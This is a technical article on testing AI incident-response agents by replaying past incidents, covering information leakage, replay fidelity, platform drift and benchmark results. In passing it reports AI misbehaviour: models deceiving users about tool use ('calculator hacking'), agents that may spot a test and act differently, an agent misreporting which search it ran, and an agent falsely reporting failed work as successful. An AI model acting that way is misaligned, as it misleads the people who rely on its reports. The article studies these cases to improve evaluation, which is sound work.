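The true cause usually becomes clear after the incident, but a fair test gives the agent only the information that was available during the incident. The software company incident.io calls its tests of this kind "time travel" evaluations, according to Product Talk's *When AI Becomes Your SRE*.

*What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) works through an invented incident in a payments service. The incident tool raises it at 18:42. An engineer acknowledges it at 18:47 and, at 19:05, adds a note about a suspicious configuration change. A colleague proposes a fix at 20:10, and the incident ends at 20:55. A tester who grades against the final ticket would mark an agent wrong for saying that the incident's status at 19:05 was "acknowledged" and right for saying it was "resolved".

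Leaving out tickets created after 19:05 wouldn't help, because this ticket already existed and the later facts are inside it. Sahu and Arora therefore rebuild each record a as of time t in two stages:

ρ(a, t) = Λ(D(a, t), t)

The first stage, D, uses fixed rules to remove comments and timeline entries dated after t. It also blanks any value with a later timestamp and any field that depends on a blanked value. The second stage, Λ, uses a language model for what the rules can't settle, such as the ticket's status or a description that mentions later events.

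| Field | Final ticket | Rebuilt for 19:05 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 10 entries | 3 entries | D |
| Time resolved | 20:55 | Blank | D |
| Root cause | Full text | Blank, because the incident is unresolved | D |
| Status | Resolved | Acknowledged | Λ |
| Description | Fix merged, service restored | Error spike, configuration change suspected | Λ |

A language model might word the description differently each time, so Sahu and Arora run it in advance for every moment on the timeline and store the results. Every agent then gets the same ticket. The system also limits what each person can see at a given moment. For example, the product manager learns about the incident from an email at 21:00, so can't see it at 19:05. An on-call agent's permissions need to be limited in the same way.

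Sahu and Arora report no accuracy figures and describe verifying a rebuilt past as an open problem. Their world is also synthetic, and a program timestamped every item in it. Real tickets are less tidy, but some keep enough history to be rebuilt without a language model. *Mining Issue Trackers* (2024) explains that the issue tracker Jira stores each change to a field with its old value, new value, author and time. *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) flags issues whose title or description someone edited after the team estimated the work, so that researchers don't predict the estimate from text that came later.

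Telemetry needs an extra timestamp that records when each entry became searchable. If a log line describes an event at 19:04 but didn't reach the search index until 19:07, a responder at 19:05 could not have seen it. A replay that filters by event time would wrongly include that line at 19:05.

### How later information leaks in

Postmortems are the most obvious source of leaks, since their summaries often mention the cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from public incident reports, from which two annotators removed sentences that gave away the cause or the repair. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was about 0.9 for reports from Microsoft Azure and Google but about 0.63 for those from GitHub and Atlassian. Separating symptoms from causes evidently takes some judgement.

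Even with a cleaned report, a model could earn points by restating the symptoms. The model receives a summary that draws on the impact statement, and the benchmark scores its answer by similarity to a reference cause. In the published example, a Gmail incident from 2022, two of the four sentences in the reference cause repeat the impact statement almost word for word. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can score well and still name the wrong cause.

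The agent's memory can leak the answer too. If the agent saved the root cause after the original incident, as Microsoft's agent does, it may look up the answer when a tester replays the incident with its current memory. The model's training data may also include a published postmortem of the incident. Private incidents avoid that problem unless the company has fine-tuned the model on them.

Statistics in the agent's memory can also reveal the answer to the incident under test, and they are easier to overlook. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022) reexamined methods that predict which warnings about code are worth acting on. Some of the methods' inputs measured the share of useful warnings in a given context, and earlier researchers had calculated that share using the answers to the test cases. A note in the agent's memory that the payment service caused 41 of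 50 checkout incidents has the same flaw if the incident under test is one of the 50.

File names can also reveal the answer. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) describes tests that check that scenario and trial names don't appear in the agent's prompt. A tester can extend this by adding a different nonsense word to every hidden field and searching everything the agent received for those words.

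### Which incidents to keep

If a company saves an incident only after finding its cause, its archive will contain mostly incidents that engineers solved. Suppose the company has 40 incidents in a year and confirms the cause of 28, and the agent identified 24 of those causes correctly. The agent's accuracy on the confirmed incidents is 86% (24/28), but its accuracy on all 40 could be anywhere from 60% (24/40), if it was wrong about the other 12, to 90% (36/40), if it was right about them. Reporting this range shows how much the unconfirmed causes could change the score.

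It is better to save the signals automatically when the alert arrives, for every serious incident and a random sample of the rest. The archive then includes incidents that often have no postmortem: false alarms, incidents that cleared up without help and incidents the agent resolved alone. Unsolved incidents are still useful because a tester can check whether the agent did anything harmful and whether it passed the problem to a person.

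Public collections are more selective. Tran and colleagues considered nine providers and dropped four, three because most of their reports lacked detail and AWS because it had published only 17. They also removed individual reports that lacked a useful account of the cause or repair. Of the 950 reports they kept, 429 came from Atlassian. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) describes a related bias, in which a model built only on bugs linked to a fix is skewed towards the behaviour of more experienced developers.

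Incidents are scarce even when a company records them all. One production engineer estimates that a well-run service produces a couple of dozen proper postmortems a year. If a quarter of 24 postmortems involve the component that changed, the tester has six cases, and each one moves the score by 17 percentage points. Datadog runs its agent on tens of thousands of scenarios a week, but it can draw on many customers. A single company can add minor incidents and pool similar services, as long as it counts a fault only once when several teams open tickets for it.

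The purpose of a test set also affects which incidents go into it. Datadog searches negative feedback for the hardest cases, which is sensible for improving an agent but makes the overall pass rate a poor estimate of the agent's accuracy in service. Google keeps its test current by running it every night on a rolling set of recent incidents, but a study of drift also needs the older incidents that drop out.

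### What generated cases can add

Wang and colleagues had a language model write 800 plans for injecting faults, based on a list of known fault types. Software agents carried out the plans on a real cluster and checked that each fault had the intended effect, because Kubernetes can work around a fault, for example by moving work to another machine. The researchers rejected 46 plans and kept 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. They know the cause in every case, which is rarely true of real incidents. The shop could generate dozens of faults around its new proxy in the same way, without waiting years for them to occur.

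The mix of faults is artificial, however. Scheduling faults make up 164 of the 754 cases, but that isn't evidence of how common they are in practice, so an agent that is well calibrated on this mix may be badly calibrated on the real one. The cases are also cleaner than real incidents. Wang and colleagues rejected faults without stable, diagnosable symptoms and kept only cases whose snapshots contain all the necessary evidence, whereas Clerk's engineers had no guarantee of either.

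Generated cases also cover only what somebody thought to describe. Saxena, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents*, generated tests for agents that move Microsoft services to a new platform. Their software selects past code changes that match documents describing the required work. In four code repositories, everything it selected was also in a set that developers had made by hand, but it found only 25–67% of that set. The developers' first version of the set also had errors, including obsolete files. When the requirements change, someone can edit the documents and generate the tests again, but a change that nobody documents would produce no new tests.

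A company can use generated cases to test a particular change, and real incidents to estimate how often the agent is right. It should report the two scores separately.

### A record for the checkout incident

The table shows a record of a 2025 incident at the shop, from before the shop began using the proxy. All the details are invented. The replay starts at 14:06, just before the agent chose a repair.

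| Item | What the shop stores | What the agent gets at 14:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Payment timeouts above 5%, sent at 14:02 on 11 November 2025 | All of it |
| Signals | Metrics, logs and traces from 13:00 to 15:00, with event and arrival times | Whatever had arrived by 14:06 |
| Background | The same signals for login, orders and search, including a harmless burst of search errors | Whatever had arrived by 14:06 |
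| Queries | 9 by the agent and 14 by engineers, with responses | A response when it asks, cut off at 14:06 |
| Topology | Only the payment service uses the pool of 100 connections; the payments team owns both | All of it |
| Versions and changes | Payment service 3.8, released the day before; search release at 13:40 | All of it |
| Tools | Definitions, documentation and permission to restart without approval | All of it |
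| Agent | Model version, instructions and memory at 14:01 | All of it, unless the test replaces its experience |
| Ticket | Every edit, with its time | The ticket as it stood at 14:06 |
| Actions | Agent restarts the payment service at 14:07; timeouts stop at 14:09 | Nothing |
| Stated confidence | 90% that the payment service is at fault | Nothing |
| Verified cause | Payment service 3.8 fails to return a connection after a declined card | Nothing |
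| Evidence | Open connections rise with declined cards; engineers reproduced the leak in a test copy | Only the signals above, without the explanation |
| Who confirmed it | Two engineers on 13 November, one of whom had not seen the agent's diagnosis | Nothing |
| How to cause it again | Run version 3.8 under normal load and send 200 declined cards | Nothing |
| Where the answer holds | While the payment service has its own pool | Nothing |

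## Replaying a past incident on the changed platform

A snapshot from 2025 contains the platform as it was in 2025. A tester who replays it unaltered in 2026 runs the 2026 agent on the 2025 platform, so the test can't show whether the agent's experience still fits the platform it now works on.

Such a replay can favour the wrong agent. Suppose the online shop has 20 recorded checkout incidents from before the shared proxy, and two versions of its agent. One version has out-of-date experience and still restarts the payment service by default, which gets 18 of the 20 right. The other has learned about the proxy, looks for it in recordings that don't contain it, and gets only 12 right. The second version might well do better on the current platform, but a company that chose between them by replaying old snapshots would deploy the first.

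### Five ways to rerun an incident

| Method | Held fixed | What varies | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replay | The old platform's signals | The agent | Low per run | Does today's agent handle the old incident as well as the earlier one did? |
| Translated record | The course of the incident | Names, topology and tools, brought up to date | An engineer's time for each incident | Can the agent diagnose the incident as it would probably look now? |
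| Fault re-injection | The fault | How the current platform reacts, and what the agent does about it | A test copy, realistic load and a reset after every run | Can the agent diagnose and repair this fault on the current platform? |
| Simulation | The modeller's rules for how the platform behaves | Faults, loads and layouts | High to build, low per run | How does the agent do on many variations of faults that people already understand? |
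| Running beside human responders | Nothing | The platform and the incidents | Little computing, but months of waiting | What would the agent have proposed in real, current incidents? |

Translating a record works well for changes in names, units and tool formats, but badly when services affect one another in a new way. For example, the translator might relabel the payment service's pool as the proxy's pool but leave the login and order metrics healthy. The record would then describe a full shared pool that harms only one of the services using it, which is unlikely to happen.

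A simulation leaves out whatever nobody thought to model. For example, a simulator of Clerk's platform would probably have omitted how slowly connections were granted, because the importance of this became clear only through the incident.

An agent that runs beside human responders receives the same alert and live telemetry but only writes down its diagnosis and proposed repair. This method includes faults that nobody has seen before. The responders should reach their own verdict before they see the agent's answer, so that the two are independent. The tester should also save the agent's answer before anyone attempts a repair, because a repair alters the telemetry. Nobody tries the agent's proposed repair, so this method can't show whether it would have worked. The agent's queries also add some load to a system that is already impaired.

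### When an agent departs from the record

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes three ways to replay an investigation. In its example, an agent traces failed database connections to a machine that ran out of memory.

- **Narrate:** a person reads through the investigation step by step, and nothing runs.
- **Mock:** a different model, or the same model with different instructions, works through the investigation again using the recorded tool outputs. A report then compares what the two runs concluded at each step and at the end.
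- **Live:** the original plan runs again on the live systems.

Mock replay is a form of recorded replay, so it tests a new model or new instructions on the old platform. Live replay runs on the current platform, but the original fault has normally gone by then. Vispute and Kadam recommend live replay for checking that an incident is resolved. It repeats the old plan instead of letting the agent make a new one, so if that plan includes a restart, it would restart a healthy service in production.

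Mock replay is difficult when the new model requests something the old one never did. Vispute and Kadam say the agent receives exactly the same tool results, but they give no rule for requests outside the record. They plan to evaluate mock replay on 50 incidents but report no results yet.

Even an unchanged agent can depart from the record. In an example from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a model handled the same faulty trade record three times and quarantined it each time. In one run, it looked up earlier fixes twice and then passed the case to a person. In the other two, it looked them up three times and didn't pass the case on.

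A tester can respond to an unrecorded request in several ways:

- Return an error or an empty result, as Wang and colleagues do, preferably with a label showing that nobody saved the data.
- Run the new query on stored telemetry. This gives a real answer if the company saved all the signals from the period and not just the original responses.
- Have another language model generate a plausible response.
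- Stop the run and count it as unscorable.

Running the query on stored telemetry is best where possible. Some requests that look new are equivalent to earlier ones, so Wang and colleagues convert equivalent requests to the same form before looking them up. If a diagnosis depended on missing or generated data, the tester should count it separately instead of marking it right or wrong.

### What OpenAI's replays predict

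OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses recorded replay on a far larger scale, with conversations instead of incidents. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and a released model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. They measured how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and used each rate as their forecast for the new model after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

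When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. For those kinds, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Replay's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

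For GPT-5.4, however, replay did better than reusing the previous model's rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better on average. Its advantage was clearer among the kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better for 8 of 11.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. Because the model and the kind of conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay. This gap explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers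 suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software used in production.

An on-call team can run the same check. Suppose the shop reruns its 2025 agent, with its 2025 memory, on 50 recorded incidents from 2025. The agent restarted the payment service in 40 of the original incidents but does so in only 30 of the replays. Replaying alone has lowered the restart rate by 20 percentage points, with no change to the agent or the platform. The team should run this check soon after making the recordings, while it still has access to the old model.

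Agents that use tools are harder to replay. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tool outputs. Another copy of GPT-5.4 acted as judge and tried to tell the real continuation of a session from the replayed one. The judge chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no extra resources. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

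A simulator that imitates the original session and old outputs could spoil a test for drift, because it will reproduce the old platform, including a connection pool that only the payment service uses. To imitate the 2026 platform, the simulator needs the current configuration and outputs.

OpenAI's results are also indirect evidence for on-call work. They measure how often a model misbehaves, but an on-call team needs to know whether a diagnosis is right. OpenAI also changed the model while keeping the context, but a test for out-of-date experience has to run the same agent on a changed platform. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method copes with sudden changes in what a model can do, such as new tools.

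### Snapshots or live systems

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) recommend against snapshots altogether. Their benchmark deploys an application on Kubernetes, injects a fault and lets the agent diagnose and repair it. They argue that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs, when a benchmark should measure how well an agent forms hypotheses, probes the system and watches how it responds over time.

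In one of their problems, the application has a connection timeout of 50 milliseconds and retries a failed request up to 30 times. Under heavy load, a brief shortage of processor time makes all requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage has passed. An agent can confirm a repair only by watching whether the overload returns.

Wang and colleagues prefer snapshots because live runs vary. The same injected fault can differ in severity, duration and reach, depending on the load, where Kubernetes places the work and which requests the system is already retrying. If two agents are tested on separate live runs, their scores may differ because the runs differed. Datadog's evaluation team reported that the company also gave up on rerunning investigations on live systems because the environments had changed.

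The criticism of snapshots is only partly fair to Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Their agents choose their own queries and can test hypotheses against the recorded responses. But a recording can't show the effect of a repair, and out-of-date experience often leads to a wrong repair. Datadog's experience is not evidence against re-injection, because its team went back to systems where the original fault had ended, whereas SREGym injects the fault again for every run.

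A tester can combine the two methods by injecting the fault once into a copy of the current platform and recording the responses to all the diagnostic queries. Wang and colleagues built their cases this way. The new snapshot shows the current platform, unlike the one from 2025. Agents with and without experience can then diagnose exactly the same evidence.

The tester then needs live runs only for repairs, which saves a lot of time. A test with 20 incidents, two arms and five runs per incident in each arm has 200 runs. SREGym gives an agent at most 30 minutes per run, so doing them all live could take 100 hours on one test copy, plus the time to reset it after each run.

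### What SREGym and SRE-Marathon measure

SREGym has 90 problems. Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, which correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the faults and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. Adding unrelated disturbances, such as a service that restarts briefly, lowered the diagnosis rate for every combination. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some dismissed evidence of the real cause because it was unrelated to that anomaly.

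The agents also repaired 22–62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed. Some kept trying repairs until one worked, while others matched a familiar symptom to a repair that happened to work. The checkout agent could likewise pass a repair test by restarting the payment service out of habit. A tester therefore has to score the diagnosis and the repair separately.

Tian and colleagues built SRE-Marathon to test agents under sustained pressure. Each run injects about 60 faults within an hour, drawn from a catalogue of 700 across three applications, so that around six are active at a time. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes with the alert history and the notes the agent has saved, and removes each fault after four to twelve minutes.

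For each fault, let a, b and c be 1 if the agent succeeds at a stage and 0 if it does not. The stages are linking the fault's alerts to an incident (a), naming the responsible service and the faulty code or setting (b), and repairing the fault before the benchmark removes it (c). The score for a run is

score = 100 × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3

and the benchmark halves it if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. An agent that diagnosed everything and repaired nothing would score 67.

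The best of ten methods scored 41.3. The second-best result, 33.5, came from a set of fixed rules with no language model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, so nearly all the points came from grouping alerts and finding causes. Several methods made service worse for users than doing nothing would have, by about 50% in the worst case. A replay should therefore include runs in which nobody acts.

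The low repair rates may partly reflect the pace. One agent scored 38.9 on runs with five faults and 25.4 on the full marathon, although Tian and colleagues note that other conditions differed too.

Neither benchmark currently measures what happens as an agent's experience goes out of date. SREGym's agents have no experience from an earlier version of the application. In SRE-Marathon, the agent keeps its notes for the whole run, but the changes it encounters are the faults, so its knowledge of the old platform is correct again once the benchmark reverses them.

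Either benchmark could be adapted. The tester would let an agent gather experience on one version of an application, then make a lasting, harmless change, such as moving several services to a shared connection pool, and inject faults into the new version. An agent without that experience would face the same faults as a control. SREGym's 47 fault types give 3,623 combinations of fault and component, which is plenty for this test.

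### Reproduce, translate or retire

The following steps turn an old incident into a test on the current platform.

1. **Describe the fault as a mechanism, without names.** Wang and colleagues store each type of fault as a template with blanks for the services and settings involved. The checkout fault would become "a service fails to return connections to a limited pool".
2. **Decide whether the fault can still occur.** An engineer who knows the current platform should do this without having seen the agent's results. If the fault can occur as before, reproduce it. If it can occur in another form, translate it. If it is now impossible, retire the incident and write down why.
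3. **Build the case.** Inject the fault into a copy of the current platform where possible. Where it is not, translate the record.
4. **Establish the correct answer again.** The cause, the best repair and the team responsible may all have changed.
5. **Check that the symptoms appear.** Confirm that the test copy is healthy, inject the fault, and make sure that it is active and has the expected effects.
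6. **Check that a reference repair works.** Apply the repair that the engineers consider correct, and watch long enough to see that the trouble does not return.

If the symptoms don't appear in step 5, Wang and colleagues allow three attempts to correct the case and then reject it. In a test for drift, a fault that no longer causes symptoms may itself be a finding, since the platform may now tolerate it.

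Running a script that just restarts everything is a useful addition to step 6. Clark and colleagues report that such a script passes 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, another benchmark of this kind, because it clears the alert without fixing the fault. If the script passes, the test can't distinguish a good repair from a habit of restarting.

Clark and colleagues also advise injecting defects instead of symptoms. If a tester fills the connection pool with a load-generating tool, the only real repair is to stop the tool, and an agent may find and stop it. Putting the original bug back gives the agent a defect to repair. Clark and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues for using such a tool, although the latter used it only to create processor load, network delay and packet loss, and introduced configuration faults and code bugs directly.

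If someone had already attempted a repair before the agent took over, the case should include the state that attempt left behind. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks that another agent had failed but reported as successful. On one set of tasks, five agents had success rates 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch. They tended to accept the earlier work instead of checking it against the request. An on-call agent could make the same mistake with a colleague's half-finished repair.

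Even when a fault can no longer occur on the changed platform, its symptom may still appear with a different cause. For every retired or translated incident, the tester should therefore identify what else could now cause that symptom and build a test case for it.

### The checkout incident on the new platform

In the shop's record from 11 November 2025, the cause is a bug that leaks connections after declined cards. That answer is correct only while the payment service has its own connection pool, so the tester can't reuse it.

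The developers have since fixed the bug, but the payment service still borrows connections, now from the proxy, so the fault could occur in a different form. To recreate it on the changed platform, the tester puts the bug back into the current version as a small patch. They then deploy the patched version in a test copy of the platform with the proxy and normal traffic from all the services.

The old instructions were to send 200 declined cards, which was more than enough to fill a pool of 100 connections. The proxy has 400 connections, and normal traffic uses 150 of them. After 200 declined cards, 350 connections are in use and nothing times out. The tester notices this when checking for symptoms and sends 300 declined cards instead. Payments now time out as they did in 2025, but logins and orders time out too.

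The payment service is still the cause. Restarting it frees the connections, but in the test it also interrupts logins for another two minutes. Gradually rolling back the faulty release works without the interruption, so the tester makes that the reference repair.

This case alone would not reveal much about the agent's experience, because an agent that always blames the payment service would name the right cause. The tester therefore adds a case in which a reporting job fills the pool, as well as one from a part of the checkout that has not changed:

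| Old incident | Decision | Case on the current platform | Correct repair | Result of the old response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service leaks connections after declined cards | Translate | The same leak fills the shared pool | Gradual rollback | Right cause, but the restart interrupts logins |
| The same symptom, with a new cause | Build a new case | A reporting job holds 300 connections | Stop the job | Wrong cause, and the fault remains |
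| Certificate for the card processor expires | Reproduce | The same fault | Renew the certificate | Still right |
| Payment service's own pool is set too small | Retire | None, because the setting no longer exists | – | – |

An agent with out-of-date experience should do well on the certificate and badly on the reporting job. If it does badly on both, the problem is probably something else.

### Checking that a replay is faithful

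A restored copy of a system may behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, showed this with 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue the run. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When tools failed 20% of the time, they diverged in 20 states.

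The five copies nevertheless agreed with one another every time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they diverged from the original run in the same way. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original.

Comparing replays only with one another would miss this fault, and so would comparing final outcomes, which were the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend reporting a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nobody has edited anything.

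A fault injected into a live copy can't be expected to match the real incident exactly, so the tester can decide beforehand how much difference is acceptable and compare typical behaviour. If, in ten injections, timeouts start three to five minutes after the first declined card, but they took 40 minutes to start in the real incident, the copy is missing something. For an old incident on a changed platform, some of that difference may come from the change itself, so it is best to run this comparison on a recent incident first.

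Comparisons should also use the tool calls the agent actually made. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching in Montreal when its request had specified Ashburn. They suggest logging each call outside the agent's control and checking the agent's account against the log.

#### Editing the history without the system

To test whether an item in an agent's history caused its mistake, a tester can remove that item and let the agent continue, but this can create a situation that would never occur in practice.

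Suppose the agent restarted the payment service at 14:07 and then failed to check the proxy. To find out whether the restart misled the agent, the tester deletes it from the conversation and resumes at 14:10. The payment service has still been running for only three minutes, and all its connections are new. The agent has no record of restarting it, so it might reasonably conclude that the service crashed and investigate that. The tester learns how the agent reacts to an unexplained restart, but not whether the original restart misled it.

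Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this combination of a repaired history and a damaged system "off-support", meaning that the agent cannot actually encounter it. They recommend starting before the event, or changing the history and the system together. Editing only the history is appropriate for testing how the agent would have responded to different information about the same system.

To compare runs with and without experience, the tester should therefore swap the agent's memory before its first action, when it has not yet changed anything. The experience should also appear where the agent normally reads it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which how often models openly corrected a false claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether the claim appeared as their own reasoning or came from a user, a tool or memory. If the deployed agent reads its experience from a memory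 file, pasting the same text into its earlier reasoning could change the result.

#### Changing one action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether changing a single action would have rescued a failed run. They restore the system to its state before a chosen step by re-executing all the earlier actions, and check that every output matches the recording exactly. Then they replace the action at that step and let the same agent continue from there five times.

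The agent might have succeeded on another attempt anyway, so they also restore the state and continue five times from the original action. The effect of the change is

effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the checkout agent resolves the incident in four of five runs after inspecting the proxy, and in one of five after restarting the payment service, the effect is 80% − 20%, or 60 percentage points.

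Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs and asked each for one replacement action per run. The best model's suggestions raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. The tasks were refunds, recalls and stock corrections in a simulated shop, whose state can be restored exactly. On a live platform, a tester would need more repetitions to allow for variation between runs.

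They also had five models watch runs in progress and intervene at most once. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding the mistake in a finished run but the weakest at intervening in time. An agent that explains an old incident well from the complete record may therefore do much worse with only the information available at the time.

### Recognising a replay by its dates

An agent may detect that an incident is a replay and behave differently, for instance by checking its work more carefully than it would in service. Dates are an obvious clue, for example if the agent's clock is set to October 2026 but every log entry is from November 2025. Old software versions can also be a clue.

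To measure how easily a model can recognise tests, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9–100% of records from conventional tests, mostly because of clues in their format. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This is encouraging for recorded replay, but the conversations were at most months old and most had no timestamped telemetry.

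The tester can make a past incident look current by setting the agent's clock back to the time of the incident or by moving all the dates forward. Moving the dates by a whole number of weeks preserves weekday traffic patterns. For example, an incident from Tuesday 11 November 2025 could move 47 weeks to Tuesday 6 October 2026. The tester also has to shift certificate expiry dates and any timestamps inside identifiers. Seasonal patterns are harder to disguise, since a shop's November traffic looks odd in October.

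The tester should decide deliberately whether to shift the dates in the agent's memory along with those of the incident. If both shift, the agent's experience stays as old as it was at the time of the incident. If only the incident shifts, the experience appears 47 weeks older, and an agent that favours recent incidents may ignore it. Shifting only the incident is appropriate when the test is about old experience on today's platform.

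Injecting faults into a current copy of the platform largely avoids the problem of the agent recognizing a replay, because the telemetry has today's dates and only the agent's memory is old. For the other methods, a tester can give a separate model pairs of real and replayed investigations and ask which one in each pair is the replay. If the model is right much more than half the time, the agent under test could probably tell as well.

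## Separating platform drift from noise, model changes and harder incidents

Suppose the online shop's agent solved 72 of 100 replayed incidents on the old platform and solves 58 of the same 100 on the current one. The agent's experience may be out of date. Alternatively, the current platform may be harder for any agent to diagnose, the provider may have changed the model, the grader may have become stricter, or the agent may have had an unlucky set of runs.

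### The four-cell comparison

To separate these explanations, the tester runs the same incidents on both platforms, each with the agent's experience and without it. The model version, prompts, tools and grader stay the same throughout. So do less obvious settings such as retry policies and timeouts, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists among the sources of variation between runs. "The same incident" here means the same fault, reproduced on each platform and scored against the answer that is correct there. With invented results:

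| Incidents solved out of 100 | Old platform | Current platform | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With experience | 72 | 58 | −14 |
| Without experience | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Advantage of experience | 12 | 3 | −9 |

The estimate is a difference of differences. Writing E for the score with experience and N for the score without it,

effect = (E_new − E_old) − (N_new − N_old) = (58 − 72) − (55 − 60) = −9

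An agent with no experience also fell by 5 points, so out-of-date experience can't explain that part of the 14-point fall. The other 9 points are attributed to the experience losing value as it went out of date. This loss isn't a reason for the shop to delete the agent's memory, because the experience still helps by 3 points on average on the current platform.

The calculation assumes that if the experience had stayed valid, the platform change would have lowered both agents' scores by the same number of points. That may be false. The agent without experience lost 5 of its 60 successes, or a twelfth. If the platform change also removed a twelfth of the other agent's 72 successes, it accounts for 6 points of that agent's drop, and out-of-date experience accounts for the remaining 8. The assumption is less reliable near the ends of the scale. For example, an agent that solves only 3 incidents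 without its notes can lose at most 3, however much harder the platform becomes.

A fifth cell helps to check the assumption. The tester gives the agent a similar amount of experience from the current platform and runs the incidents there again. If it solves 68, the agent scores 10 points lower with out-of-date experience than with valid experience, and the tester can calculate this loss without data from the old platform. Xu and colleagues measured the loss this way with their three arms. The shop can only do this once the current platform has had enough incidents or injected faults for the agent to learn from.

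To remove an agent's experience, the tester has to clear the memory files, skills, runbooks and index of past incidents, and undo any fine-tuning. Emptying the memory also shortens the prompt, which may change how well the agent works. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have therefore proposed, but not yet run, a control that replaces the history with harmless text of the same length. The empty version is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the memory, while the harmless text helps test whether a difference in performance comes from the memory's contents rather than the length of the prompt.

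### How certain are the 14 points and the 9?

Because the incidents are the same on both platforms, the tester can compare them one by one. Suppose that with experience, 50 incidents pass on both platforms, 20 fail on both, 22 turn from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. Only the last 30 carry information about the direction of change. If the platform change made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided test, known as McNemar's test, is therefore

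p = 2 × P(at least 22 heads in 30 tosses) ≈ 0.016

A split this uneven would be fairly unlikely by chance. The standard error of the fall, and its approximate 95% interval, are

standard error = √(22 + 8 − 14²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points

14 ± 1.96 × 5.3 = roughly 4 to 24 points

If the tester had used 100 different incidents on each platform and got the same totals, the interval would be roughly 1 to 27 points.

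The 9 points are less certain because they depend on four scores, each with its own noise. Suppose that without experience, 15 incidents turn from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. The standard error of that 5-point fall is about 5.0. If the changes in the two arms are unrelated,

standard error of the effect = √(5.3² + 5.0²) ≈ 7.3 points

9 ± 1.96 × 7.3 = roughly −5 to 23 points

The data show fairly clearly that the agent got worse, but they don't show that its experience is the reason. The interval narrows if the same incidents get harder in both arms. With a correlation of 0.5 between the changes, it would be about −1 to 19. The tester can estimate the interval by bootstrap, which means drawing 100 incidents at random with replacement, keeping each incident's four results together, recalculating the effect, and repeating this several thousand times. If several incidents come from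 one underlying fault, the tester should draw faults instead of incidents and keep each fault's incidents together.

An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84) to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level. Detecting a 9-point effect therefore requires a standard error of 3.2 points, or about 510 incidents if the changes are unrelated. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did the same kind of calculation for their proposed experiment and expect to detect differences of 8–10 points with 288 starting states and three runs of each in every arm. An earlier draft gave 4–5 points, which they found did not follow from their formula.

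### What repeated runs add

An agent can solve an incident on one attempt and fail the same incident on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

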